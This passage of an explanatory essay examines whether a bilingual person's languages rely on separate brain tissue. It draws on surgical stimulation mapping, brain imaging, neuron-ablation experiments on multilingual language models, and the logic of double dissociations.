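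When surgeons test a site with more than one task, it becomes harder to call it a "French site." Roux and colleagues describe an English patient who had learned French at about ten. At four sites, he made errors only when reading French and could still name pictures in French. Across all 40 patients, stimulation disturbed one language in both reading and naming at only 12 sites. The researchers also asked seven patients who translated for a living to read a text in L2 and translate it aloud into L1. Stimulation disturbed translation at only three of the 26 sites where it had disturbed some task in these patients. The translators could therefore still translate at most of the sites where a simpler task had failed, though they may have paraphrased around words they couldn't retrieve.

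Stimulation can separate two tasks within one language just as sharply. *Electrical cortical stimulation can impair production of the alphabet without impairing counting* describes a patient who could count to 20 during stimulation but could not recite the alphabet. Stimulation also stopped the patient from writing the alphabet on all eight trials, but never from writing the numbers 1 to 20. A selective failure shows that two tasks depend on a patch of cortex to different degrees. Even when the tasks use different languages, they may differ in many other ways that could explain the failure.

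Some sites may matter because they carry signals between parts of the language network. *Cortical sites critical to language function act as connectors between language subnetworks* found that places where stimulation caused language errors had unusually strong links between different modules of the network. Hernández and colleagues report single-language sites in the supplementary motor area, a region known mainly for starting and controlling movement. They think these sites help choose words, so the words themselves could be stored elsewhere.

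If a language's words were available only at single-language sites, surgeons who mapped just one language should sometimes have destroyed the other. Fernandez-Coello and colleagues know of no study describing a lasting deficit in a language that the surgeon had not tested. But they point out that hospitals seldom test the languages of multilingual patients who have surgery without mapping, so a loss could easily go unrecorded. Roux and colleagues cite one Spanish-English patient who had a selective deficit after surgeons removed a malformation of her blood vessels. Mapping also doesn't reliably identify all the tissue that matters. Zhu, Korona and colleagues (2025) note in *Electrical Cortical Stimulation for Language Mapping in Epilepsy Surgery* that language deficits can follow surgery even when surgeons have mapped language.

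### Why brain scans mostly show overlap

Functional MRI (fMRI) lets researchers study healthy bilinguals by tracking the changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve activity. In *Convergent Cortical Representation of Semantic Processing in Bilinguals* (1999), people made decisions about the meanings of Spanish and English words. The same frontal regions responded to both languages, and a direct comparison found no difference between them. But *Distinct cortical areas associated with native and second languages*, an influential 1997 study, found that people who had learned their second language late used different parts of Broca's area for their two languages. Early bilinguals used the same parts for both, and neither group showed much separation in Wernicke's area.

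A difference between scans of two languages is weak evidence for separate sites unless it is larger than the difference between repeated scans of the same task. Mahendra, Plante and colleagues made this comparison in *fMRI variability and the localization of languages in the bilingual brain*, which included early and later learners of a second language. They found that the areas active for the two languages were no further apart than the areas active in repeated runs of one task. Stimulation studies would benefit from the same control, which would require surgeons to map one language twice in the same operation.

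Saima Malik-Moraleda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues reported in 2022 that speakers of 45 languages from 12 families use much the same network, mainly in the left hemisphere, when they listen to their native language. That study compared different people, so it doesn't directly show whether one brain uses the same tissue for two languages. Their 2024 study is more relevant because it tested 34 polyglots, who each spoke at least five languages. All the languages activated all areas of the network, and apart from the native language, those that people knew better produced stronger responses. Languages they didn't know also activated the network, so activity in a region is poor evidence that the region stores the language a person is hearing.

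A 2019 meta-analysis by Cargnelutti and colleagues pooled the locations of brain activity from many studies and found that a second language activated a wider set of regions than a first language. The extra regions included areas for executive control, which helps people direct attention and suppress unwanted responses. Their activity may reflect the extra effort of using a second language rather than a separate place for storing it.

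Researchers have proposed two hypotheses to explain the overlap. The shared-substrate hypothesis holds that both languages use the same neural tissue. The convergence hypothesis, which David Green proposed in 2003, also predicts that as people become more proficient in L2, their brains come to process it as native speakers' brains do. If so, overlap should depend more on proficiency than on the age at which someone learned L2. Połczyńska and Bookheimer found the opposite in surgical patients: languages learned early overlapped more with L1, and proficiency made no clear difference. However, the patients spoke 191 of the 227 later languages with a known proficiency level very well, which left little variation for detecting an effect of proficiency.

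Two languages can overlap on a brain scan even if some neurons respond to only one of them. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often two or three millimetres wide, and each contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Suppose 80% of the neurons in one voxel respond to both Arabic and French, 10% only to Arabic and 10% only to French. The total response will be the same for both languages, and the scan will show complete overlap.

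Some methods can detect such mixtures indirectly. One uses the fact that neurons respond less when a stimulus repeats. If the response recovers when only the language changes, some of the neurons must distinguish between languages. According to Martín-Fernández and colleagues, a 2003 study of Chinese-English bilinguals found this recovery in areas that also responded to meaning, though the effort of switching languages could have produced it too. In another study they describe, a computer program learned to recognize from people's brain activity which object they were naming in Dutch. It could then recognize the object when they named it in French, which suggests that the two languages share at least the meanings of words.

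Finely mixed cells can explain the overlap on scans, but not the surgical results. A stimulation site of nearly a square centimetre contains about as much cortex as ten voxels. If Arabic-only and French-only cells were evenly mixed there, the current would disturb both kinds, and both languages would fail. A true single-language site requires patches of several millimetres in which one language depends on the tissue much more than the other. Scans could miss even these patches, because researchers usually blur the images and average them across people, and Lucas found that the sites' locations varied unpredictably between patients.

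### Three views of the evidence

Połczyńska and Bookheimer give the most weight to separate sites, although they accept that shared ones exist. Whichever view is correct, surgeons have good reason to assume that separate sites exist, because a patient could lose a language if they overlook one. Mapping a second language led Roux's team to change the operation in 18 of 40 patients.

Chen and colleagues favour a single integrated system, which can explain why disturbing shared tissue might stop the weaker language first. It less easily explains sites where only the stronger language fails, unless these are measurement errors.

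Paradis takes a position between these two. Roux and colleagues quote him as saying that both languages belong to "micro-anatomical" subsystems within the same large regions. Quiñones and colleagues similarly propose small language-specific circuits in the superior temporal gyrus, alongside shared tissue below it. This view fits the combined evidence best, partly because subsystems of unspecified size could produce almost any ratio of shared to single-language sites. It gives the second premise only limited support. Parts of naming may well depend on tissue that matters more for one language, but no stimulation study has found a site that a person needs for everything they do in that language and for nothing in the other.

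## How selectively a language fails when parts of a model are removed

Researchers can give a language model the same test in every language before and after an ablation, which makes it far easier than in a patient to check whether the damage is selective. But they first have to decide what to remove, and they disagree about how to find the neurons or weights that matter for a language. Whether a language seems to fail alone depends on what they remove and how they score the tests.

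### Neurons that fire mostly for one language

The best-known method relies on when neurons are active. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, gave models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and recorded how often each neuron's activation rose above zero. Let $p_j^k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which neuron $j$ is active. Dividing each share by the neuron's total across languages gives $\tilde p_j^k$, and the neuron's score is the entropy of these values:

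$$\mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k \tilde p_j^k \ln \tilde p_j^k$$

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. For example, a neuron active on 60% of Vietnamese tokens but only 3% of English and 3% of Chinese tokens scores 0.37, while one equally active in all three scores 1.10. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, provided that each was active often enough in at least one language.

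In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a model from 2023, about 23,000 neurons were identified as language-specific. Setting the Chinese ones to zero lowered the average score of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, as graded by GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 10. The French score fell only from 4.19 to 3.56. Zeroing random neurons changed no language's score by more than 0.3. The damage was less selective between related languages. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62 points and the Spanish score by 1.50.

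A low LAPE score shows when a neuron is active, but not whether the model needs it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages can still count as specific to each of them under LAPE. About a quarter of the neurons that Tang and colleagues found for Chinese and Japanese were the same. According to *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which neurons are selected also depends heavily on the thresholds researchers set.

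Some of these neurons may respond to something that accompanies a language, such as its script, rather than to the language itself. When Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered a Chinese question in a mixture of English and Traditional Chinese characters. It had evidently not lost Chinese altogether, so some of the neurons may have had more to do with the script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), a later study that uses LAPE, makes a similar claim about multilingual models in general.

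Texts in different languages also tend to cover different subjects. If Chinese Wikipedia contains more about China than other editions do, a neuron that responds to Chinese history could be mistaken for a Chinese-language neuron. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) calculated the same kind of entropy for texts from six cultures. On average, about 43% of the neurons it classed as specific to a culture were also specific to that culture's language.

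### Neurons that contribute to the output

Le and Li object that activity is not the same as necessity, and their method, CRANE, begins with each neuron's contribution to the model's output. They use a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the output score and divides it among the components that produced it, working backward through the network. The total stays the same from layer to layer:

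$$\sum_j R_j^{(\ell)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell-1)}$$

Repeating this for many texts gives each neuron a distribution of relevance values in each language. Le and Li summarize the shape of the distribution by its kurtosis,

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(R-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close to the mean and a few lie far from it. If a neuron's relevance is 1 in one text out of a hundred and 0 in the others, its kurtosis is 98. If its relevance is 1 in half the texts, its kurtosis is only 1. Le and Li shortlist neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others, then set their outputs to zero and measure the harm.

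Kurtosis is a questionable way to find the neurons a language needs, because it stays the same when the same amount is added to every relevance value. A neuron that contributed heavily to every Vietnamese sentence could therefore score lower than one that mattered in only a few. Le and Li accept that other statistics might measure other aspects of a neuron's role, and they treat the ablation, rather than the kurtosis, as the real test.

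They ran that test on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which was trained mostly on English. They tested English with MMLU and Chinese with C-Eval, which are separate collections of exam questions, and Vietnamese with Belebele, which measures reading comprehension. Ablating the Vietnamese set reduced accuracy from 0.3722 to 0.2233 in Vietnamese, from 0.4579 to 0.3517 in English, and from 0.3470 to 0.2816 in Chinese.

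Le and Li summarize such results in a score called LangSpec-F1, which combines two quantities. Precision compares the target language's drop with the largest drop in any other language, so 0.5 means that the two drops are equal. Recall is the fraction of the target language's original score that the ablation removed. In the Vietnamese case, where English had the largest other drop,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.1489}{0.1489 + 0.1062} = 0.584 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{0.1489}{0.3722} = 0.400$$

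LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.4747$$

This was the highest value for any set of neurons on these tests.

### Subtracting what guessing earns

Each question on these tests has four options, so a model that knows nothing will get about 25% right. The intact model's Vietnamese score of 0.3722 was therefore only 0.1222 better than guessing. A fairer measure of the damage is the share of this above-chance performance that the ablation removed:

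$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{score before} - \text{score after}}{\text{score before} - 0.25}$$

For English under the Vietnamese ablation, this is 0.1062 divided by 0.2079, or 51%. The table applies the formula to the accuracies that Le and Li published, and the resulting percentages do not appear in their paper.

| Neurons ablated | English loss | Chinese loss | Vietnamese loss | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
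| CRANE's English set | 53% | 69% | 75% | 0.33 |
| CRANE's Chinese set | 10% | 16% | 31% | 0.08 |
| CRANE's Vietnamese set | 51% | 67% | 122% | 0.47 |
| Random, matched to English set | 16% | 30% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Random, matched to Chinese set | 10% | 31% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Random, matched to Vietnamese set | 4% | 21% | 10% | 0.06 |

Ablating the Vietnamese set removed all of the model's above-chance performance in Vietnamese, but also half of it in English and two thirds of it in Chinese. Clinicians would call this pattern in a patient differential impairment, not selective impairment. It is harder to argue that the English set consists of English neurons, because ablating it removed a smaller share of above-chance performance in English than in either of the other languages.

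The 122% means Vietnamese fell slightly below chance, to 201 correct answers out of 900, when guessing would average 225. This could be bad luck, or the damaged model may have favoured one option regardless of the question. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, saw such a bias after zeroing the weights most important for Arabic. On an Arabic exam, the model's average probability for option A rose from 0.36 to 0.64, and its accuracy on questions where A was wrong fell from 25.6% to 1.5%. Such a drop may reflect how the model picks an option more than how much Arabic it still understands.

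Ablating any of the CRANE sets hurt Vietnamese the most proportionally, followed by Chinese and then English. Vietnamese was also the only language with a reading comprehension test, so these neurons may have mattered for reading a passage rather than for Vietnamese. General fragility of Vietnamese is a less likely explanation, because ablating the random sets harmed Chinese the most. There is also some evidence of an effect specific to Vietnamese. Ablating the Vietnamese set harmed English and Chinese almost exactly as much as ablating the English set did, but the model answered only 201 Vietnamese questions correctly without the Vietnamese set, compared with 253 without the English set.

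Removing the Chinese set lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 3.1. Neither change is large, and correcting for chance magnifies both because the intact model scored only 9.7 points above guessing in Chinese.

Le and Li also ablated the neurons that LAPE identified, which barely changed these scores. The largest drop was 1.2 points, and ablating LAPE's Vietnamese set raised the Vietnamese score by ten questions. Ablating random sets hurt the scores more than ablating LAPE's in all nine comparisons. These results don't necessarily contradict the larger effects that Tang and colleagues found, since they used a model ten times the size and graded written answers. Other neurons may also have compensated for the ablated ones, but multiple-choice scores can't show whether they did.

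When Le and Li graded written answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, the pattern changed again. Ablating CRANE's Vietnamese set reduced the English grade from 3.23 to 2.13 but the Vietnamese grade only from 1.93 to 1.71. The intact model's Vietnamese was already poor, and because the scale starts at 1, its grade had little room to fall. The Chinese set, which had done badly on the exam questions, now harmed Chinese the most.

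CRANE's most selective result came when Le and Li took the neuron sets they had found in the original model and ablated them in its chat version, which had received further training to follow instructions. Without the Vietnamese set, the chat model lost 77% of its above-chance performance in Vietnamese, 22% in Chinese and 13% in English. This is much closer to selective impairment, but the LangSpec-F1 was lower than before, at 0.43. The score rises with the severity of the damage as well as its selectivity, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean that the damage was more selective.

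### Weights that every language needs

Another approach looks for important weights instead of neurons. The direct way to measure a weight's importance would be to set it to zero and see how much worse the model predicts text, but this would take billions of separate tests. Zhang and colleagues use an approximation based on the gradient $g_j$, which measures how fast the prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ changes as weight $\theta_j$ changes:

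$$I_j = \left|\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta \mid \theta_j = 0)\right| \approx |g_j \theta_j|$$

Multiplying the rate of change by the weight's distance from zero approximates the effect of removing the weight. The estimate works well if the error changes almost linearly over that distance. The method also assesses each weight separately, whereas the experimenters then remove millions together.

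For each of six languages (Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese), Zhang and colleagues selected the 1% of weights with the highest importance. To find the weights specific to Russian, they excluded any that were also on another language's list. Zeroing the remaining Russian weights in LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity on Russian from 12.1 to 41.4. Perplexity on Italian rose only from 14.9 to 16.3, but on Ukrainian it more than doubled, from 9.4 to 22.6. Ukrainian was not one of the six languages, so the procedure could not have excluded weights that it shared with Russian. The weights are therefore specific to Russian only in comparison with the other five languages, and a different comparison group would have given a different set.

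Yang Cui and colleagues adapted this approach to study the brain in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They trained six models further on novels in English, Chinese and French, one language at a time, and added up the gradients over the training steps $t$. A weight's importance for language $L$ was

$$I_L(\theta_i) = |\theta_i| \sum_t \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_L}{\partial \theta_i^{(t)}}\right|$$

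The 1% of weights with the highest total across the three languages formed what they call the core. To find the weights specific to a language $A$, they ranked every weight by its importance in each language and compared its percentile rank $P$ in $A$ with its higher rank in the other two:

$$S_{i,A} = P_{i,A} - \max(P_{i,B}, P_{i,C})$$

The French-specific set can include weights that are not especially important for French. A weight at the 60th percentile of importance for French and the 5th for both other languages scores 0.55, while one at the 99th percentile for French and the 70th for the others scores only 0.29.

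Cui and colleagues then tested how well the models predicted brain activity. They used existing fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their native language. They gave each model the same text and used its final-layer vectors to predict activity throughout the cortex. Setting the core to zero reduced the correlation between predicted and measured activity by an average of 60.32%.

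The same ablation raised the perplexity of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Assigning equal probability to each of the model's roughly 150,000 tokens would have given a perplexity of only about 150,000, so the damaged model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

As a control, Cui and colleagues zeroed randomly chosen weights to test whether losing any 1% of the weights would do the same damage. This control can't show that the core weights are specially connected to the features of language that the brain responds to, because a severely damaged model will predict almost anything badly. They acknowledge this problem and suggest varying how many weights are removed, and comparing the core with other sets of weights whose removal harms the model's language equally.

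Random sets are a weak control here because a few weights can have enormous effects. Zhang and colleagues found that resetting one weight in LLaMA-2-13B to its initial value raised perplexity from 5.9 to about 83,000. A random 1% of the weights has only a 1% chance of including any particular weight, while a method that selects important weights is likely to include that one. Such weights can't explain every collapse. Zhang and colleagues also caused one by removing enough of the other important weights while leaving the most sensitive parts of the network intact, though neither result shows what the weights do for language.

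Cui and colleagues also point out that prediction worsened mainly in the brain's language areas. The intact models had predicted those areas best, so prediction had the most room to worsen there, which makes the finding less informative.

The language-specific sets of weights provide better evidence about selectivity, because removing them left the models largely functional. In one Mistral model, removing the weights for a language reduced prediction most for native speakers of that language. The effects were smaller than those of removing the core, and removing either the English or the French set reduced prediction more for both English and French listeners than for Chinese listeners. Some of the selected weights may also reflect subject or style, because the novels used for training differed between languages. The English weights came from training on *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice*,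 and the Chinese weights from books including *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

### The same questions in seven languages

The strongest evidence of selective harm comes from a method published in September 2026, in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026). LAPE records only whether an activation is above zero, but neurons in many current models can also have negative activations, and these affect the output too. The new method compares the full range of a neuron's activations in each pair of languages. If $f$ and $g$ are the probability densities of a neuron's activation $v$ in two languages, their overlap is the area that lies under both curves:

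$$\text{overlap}(f,g) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\int |f(v) - g(v)|\,dv$$

An overlap of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they share no values. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least. If every pair of languages from opposite groups has an overlap below a threshold, the neuron counts as specific to the smaller group, which may contain one language or several.

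This procedure found English neurons that LAPE had missed. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 70% of them had a negative average activation on English text. Setting the English neurons to zero had almost no effect, because zero was close to their normal value for English. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average on text in the other languages substantially raised the model's prediction error on English.

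With this kind of replacement, the method did 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron as LAPE, averaged over seven languages on Wikipedia text. Much of this advantage comes from the replacement value. The ratio falls to about 2.4 when recalculated from the published results for setting activations to zero. Zeroing the new method's neurons did slightly less total damage than zeroing LAPE's, but there were about a third fewer of them.

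Damage per neuron measures efficiency, but the method was also selective. Replacing the activations of a language's neurons more than tripled perplexity in that language on average, and raised it by less than 1% in the others. Changing the activations of the same number of random neurons in each layer by an equivalent amount produced about 1% of the effect and harmed all languages equally.

They then tested the models on Belebele, a reading comprehension test with the same 900 questions in each language, which Le and Li had used only for Vietnamese. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 47.0% before the ablations and lost 4.9 percentage points in the target language, or 22% of its above-chance performance. The other languages barely changed on average, and none lost more than 2.4 points. SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model from 2025, lost 27% of its above-chance performance in the target language.

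Across the seven ablations of Llama-3.1-8B, 612 of the 6,300 answers in the target language went from correct to wrong, and 301 went from wrong to correct. In the other languages, only 314 of 37,800 answers changed in either direction. The model kept most of its abilities in the target language, but this result is much closer to selective impairment than CRANE's result on the 2023 model.

Chinese was the exception, as the method assigned only 27 neurons to Chinese alone and replacing their activations had almost no effect. About 93% of the neurons it linked to Chinese were specific to a group of languages, most often Chinese and Japanese. Ablating the neurons for that pair harmed both languages. This model may therefore have no large set of neurons whose removal would harm Chinese but not Japanese, at least none that the method can find.

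The main findings also held in Llama-3.1-70B and in Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically to handle many languages. In both, the effect was again weakest for Chinese. All the tests used the same seven languages, so it remains unclear whether a less common language would have its own neurons or share them with a related language.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test of selectivity should use the same items in every language, as Belebele does. Otherwise a difference between the tests can look like a difference between the languages. The Bilingual Aphasia Test is designed to avoid this problem in patients. Translated items may still differ in difficulty, but the intact model's scores provide a baseline for each language. Scores should also be corrected for guessing in each language separately, because a five-point drop from 30% is not equivalent to a five-point drop from 80%. If the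 intact model scored barely above chance, researchers should choose another test or a better model.

Experimenters should test several random sets, each with as many components as the chosen set and from the same layers. If the ablation is very destructive, they also need comparison sets that do as much damage overall, because random sets seldom do. The September 2026 experiments come closest to this standard, but they used random neurons only when measuring how well the model predicted text, not when testing it on Belebele. Even an experiment that met the standard would show only that the ablation damaged one language more than others, not whether the neurons hold that language or steer the model towards using it.

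Patients can provide every part of this test except a baseline from before the damage, so the best ablation results are stronger evidence for the first premise than any case report of selective aphasia.

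## What a double dissociation proves about separate systems

Suppose a woman loses her French after a stroke but keeps her Arabic. Her French may have depended on tissue that her Arabic never used, as the second premise of the localization claim requires. Or both languages may have used the same tissue, and French needed more of it. Neuropsychologists call her case a single dissociation, and it can't show which explanation is right. They therefore look for another patient who lost Arabic but kept French. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation. The equivalent in a language model is a pair of ablations, one that disables French but not Arabic and another that does the reverse.

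### The classical argument

Davies's *Double Dissociation* traces the idea to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced it in 1955. Teuber knew that damage to the temporal lobes makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. If the same damage spares touch, sight might just be more vulnerable than touch. But if damage elsewhere impairs touch and spares sight, the vulnerability of sight can't explain both results.

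Two memory patients show how persuasive a double dissociation can be. After surgery on both temporal lobes, H.M. could not form new long-term memories, but he could still repeat six digits. This fit the 1960s theory that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, since H.M. might have lost only the later stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described K.F., who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. Under the existing theory, K.F.'s short-term memory impairment should have prevented this learning, and psychologists began to favour models with a separate route into long-term memory.

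Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof" of separate locations. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion doesn't follow logically, though he later defended the inference as "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

### One resource, two crossing curves

Shallice showed in 1988 that a single system can produce a weak double dissociation. In the weak form, one patient does better in French than in Arabic and the other does the reverse, but both may be impaired in both languages.

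Suppose that all words, Arabic and French, use connections from the same pool, and that damage leaves a random share $r$ of these connections. An Arabic word works if one particular connection survives. A French word has three connections and works if at least two of them survive. The expected scores are

$$\text{Arabic} = 100r \qquad \text{French} = 100(3r^2 - 2r^3)$$

Suppose that retrieving an Arabic word takes one connection, while retrieving a French word takes any two of three. Both scores are 100 before the damage. A patient who keeps a random 70% of the connections scores 70 in Arabic and 78 in French, because French can lose one connection per word and still work. A patient who keeps only 30% scores 30 in Arabic and 22 in French, because two connections for the same word rarely survive. A neurologist might conclude that each patient had lost a different language system, when they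 differ only in how severe the damage was.

This explanation fails for the strong form, in which each patient keeps one language at its premorbid level. Suppose Amina has kept her Arabic but not her French, and Karim has kept his French but not his Arabic. If a single resource explained both cases, one patient would have at least as much of it left as the other. More of the resource never lowers a score, so that patient should do at least as well as the other in both languages. But Amina does better in Arabic and Karim does better in French. No pair of curves can produce this result if the same two curves apply to both people.

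In practice, "at its premorbid level" usually means "within the normal range", which reopens the gap slightly. Suppose the normal range starts at 90, and Amina scores 91 in Arabic and 70 in French, while Karim scores 89 and 98. Each has one normal and one impaired language. But the two-point difference in Arabic could easily be chance, in which case Karim may only have milder damage to the same system. Davies therefore follows Shallice in requiring each patient to be significantly better than the other in one of the languages.

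### Crossed deficits from shared parts

Even if a single shared resource is ruled out, both languages may still share two resources. If French relies heavily on one and Arabic on the other, partial damage to either resource can impair the language that relies on it more and leave the other language apparently intact.

Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* gives an example of almost complete overlap. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Someone who knew nothing about anatomy might infer that the body has separate systems for digesting prawns and peanuts. Similarly, French and Arabic could share nearly all their machinery and still fail separately if each had one small, indispensable part of its own. The second premise would then be true, but a researcher who called French's small part "the French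 system" would leave out most of what French depends on.

Crossed deficits can arise even when two tasks normally use the same parts. Chater compares writing on a blackboard with picking fruit, both of which people do standing up and with their dominant hand. Someone who injures that hand can't write but can pick fruit with the other hand, while someone who injures their legs can't pick fruit but can write sitting down. The deficits cross only because each task has a back-up for a different part. Bilingual patients may have back-ups too. Paradis thinks some of them fall back on conscious knowledge of a language they learned at school. A language may therefore survive because the patient has a substitute for the damaged tissue, even if both languages normally use that tissue.

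### Damaging networks to see what happens

To see whether these possibilities occur in actual systems, psychologists began damaging artificial networks whose structure they knew. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used a network that he and Shallice had described in 1993. They had trained it to read 40 written words by way of their meanings. Its letter units activated a rough pattern of meaning, which a loop through "clean-up" units then refined. Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract ones.

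Removing 20% of the connections from the letters severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections in the clean-up loop impaired concrete words more. Patients show the same contrast. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. No part of the network was reserved for either kind of word. Concrete words relied more on the loop because they had more features to refine, and abstract words relied more on the connections from the letters.

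Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the disagreement is mainly about the word "module", since the two pathways do different jobs. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested a simpler design with only two sets of connections, one from letters to meanings and one among the meanings. They made ten copies of each of ten trained networks and randomly removed 10% to 80% of the connections in one set. Damage to the letter-to-meaning connections usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage it harmed concrete words more in some networks. Damage to the same set of connections could therefore produce either deficit. But they counted any network that did worse on one kind of word, without requiring a minimum gap, so their result concerns the weak form.

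Chance alone can produce a double dissociation in a system with a single pathway. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a single-pathway network to form the plurals of 2,280 English nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They then damaged it in 1,065 separate trials, removing a random 3% of the connections each time. Some damaged networks did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the reverse. The small number of irregular nouns exaggerated the spread in those scores, because the test contained only 26 and the intact network got 20 right, so a single noun changed the score by 5% of its baseline.

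Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow later applied a stricter standard to 13,720 networks, each missing a random 1% of its connections. They counted a dissociation only when a network kept at least 95% of baseline performance on one kind of verb and no more than 50% on the other. According to Davies, 126 networks lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and only one showed the opposite pattern.

In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained 20 networks, each with 16 hidden units, to copy a string of eight binary digits but flip the last three whenever the first four were all the same. They then disabled one hidden unit at a time and checked what it had been doing. On average, 4.75 units per network mattered more for the exceptions and 3.9 mattered more for ordinary copying.

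Medler and colleagues trained another network to classify logical arguments. Disabling one unit caused 192 errors, all on "If … then" problems, and disabling another caused 192 errors, all on "Not both … and" problems. This is a very clean double dissociation, but when they examined the "If … then" unit in the intact network, it responded to both kinds of problem. The deficits correctly indicated some specialization but understated what this unit did.

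All these networks were tiny by current standards. Bullinaria argues that in a small network, one unit can affect the output so strongly that removing it causes erratic errors. When he and Chater enlarged their networks, apparent double dissociations became single dissociations, with regular items always surviving damage better. The effects of damage may not average out even in current language models, which have hundreds of thousands of neurons, since Zhang and colleagues found a single weight that could wreck a 13-billion-parameter model.

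Bullinaria also produced crossed deficits in a larger network with no separate parts. He trained it on 200 regular patterns and 20 irregular ones, presenting the irregular ones about 30 times as often. Light damage mostly destroyed the regular patterns, while heavy damage mostly destroyed the irregular ones. By carefully choosing the amounts and types of damage, he obtained a full crossover. Two languages could have similarly offsetting advantages if one has plenty of training text but no close relatives in the data, while the other has little text but can benefit from several related languages.

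### The best explanation, not the only one

Davies accepts that double dissociations can arise without separate systems, but he thinks the critics are attacking a rule that researchers never needed. Like Max Coltheart, one of the founders of cognitive neuropsychology, he treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Evidence elsewhere in science doesn't logically entail the theory that explains it either. What matters is how much more probable a double dissociation (DD) is if there are two systems than if there is one:

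$$\frac{P(\text{two} \mid \text{DD})}{P(\text{one} \mid \text{DD})} = \frac{P(\text{DD} \mid \text{two})}{P(\text{DD} \mid \text{one})} \times \frac{P(\text{two})}{P(\text{one})}$$

Plunkett and Bandelow's counts give an estimate for one system. If we pick two of their damaged networks at random, the chance that they form a double dissociation is

$$\frac{2 \times 126 \times 1}{13{,}720^2} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million}$$

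Davies suggests completing the comparison by damaging a network with two separate pathways in the same way. If crossed pairs were more common there, finding one would favour two systems, though other evidence could still outweigh it.

The logic of this defence is right, but the figure of 1.3 in a million is misleading when applied to case reports, because neurologists don't pick two patients at random. As Juola and Plunkett point out, they write up the unusual ones, and a search through thousands of people could well turn up a one-in-13,720 case. It is more informative to compare how often each deficit occurs. In the single-pathway network, one deficit was 126 times as common as its opposite, and there would be less reason to expect such a lopsided result from two separate pathways. The two directions were fairly even in Fabbro's unselected series of bilinguals, but the series contained only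 differences of degree, and very few patients had a clear gap between their languages.

### Were the two patients alike before the damage?

The argument that the strong form rules out a single resource assumed that the same curves applied to both Amina and Karim. Neuropsychologists call the general version of this assumption universality, meaning that healthy people's minds have the same basic components, although these may work better in some people than in others.

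This assumption is less likely to hold for bilingual people than for most. Suppose Amina and Karim both speak Arabic and French, but Amina has mainly used Arabic and Karim French. Suppose also that, in both of them, a well-practised language needs little of a shared resource and a less practised one needs a lot. The same stroke could then spare Amina's Arabic and Karim's French. Even a strong double dissociation would therefore not show that either of them had separate systems for the two languages. Matching patients for age of learning, proficiency and use would help, where records allow it.

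Knowing where the lesions are can strengthen the inference, but only if people's brains are laid out alike. Davies illustrates this with an imaginary brain that has two locations, where a single system spread over the whole brain has a 0.1% chance of producing a double dissociation. Two systems might also be spread out, or each might occupy its own location, in which case lesions in different places would produce a double dissociation 10% of the time. If both arrangements are equally likely, finding a double dissociation favours two systems over one by a factor of 25.5. Learning that the lesions were in different places raises the factor to 50.5. But if the two systems are as likely to have swapped places between the patients as not, the factor returns to 25.5, so knowing the lesion locations adds no evidence. Davies's numbers are invented, but the concern applies to bilinguals, because Lucas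 found that the locations of single-language sites varied unpredictably from person to person.

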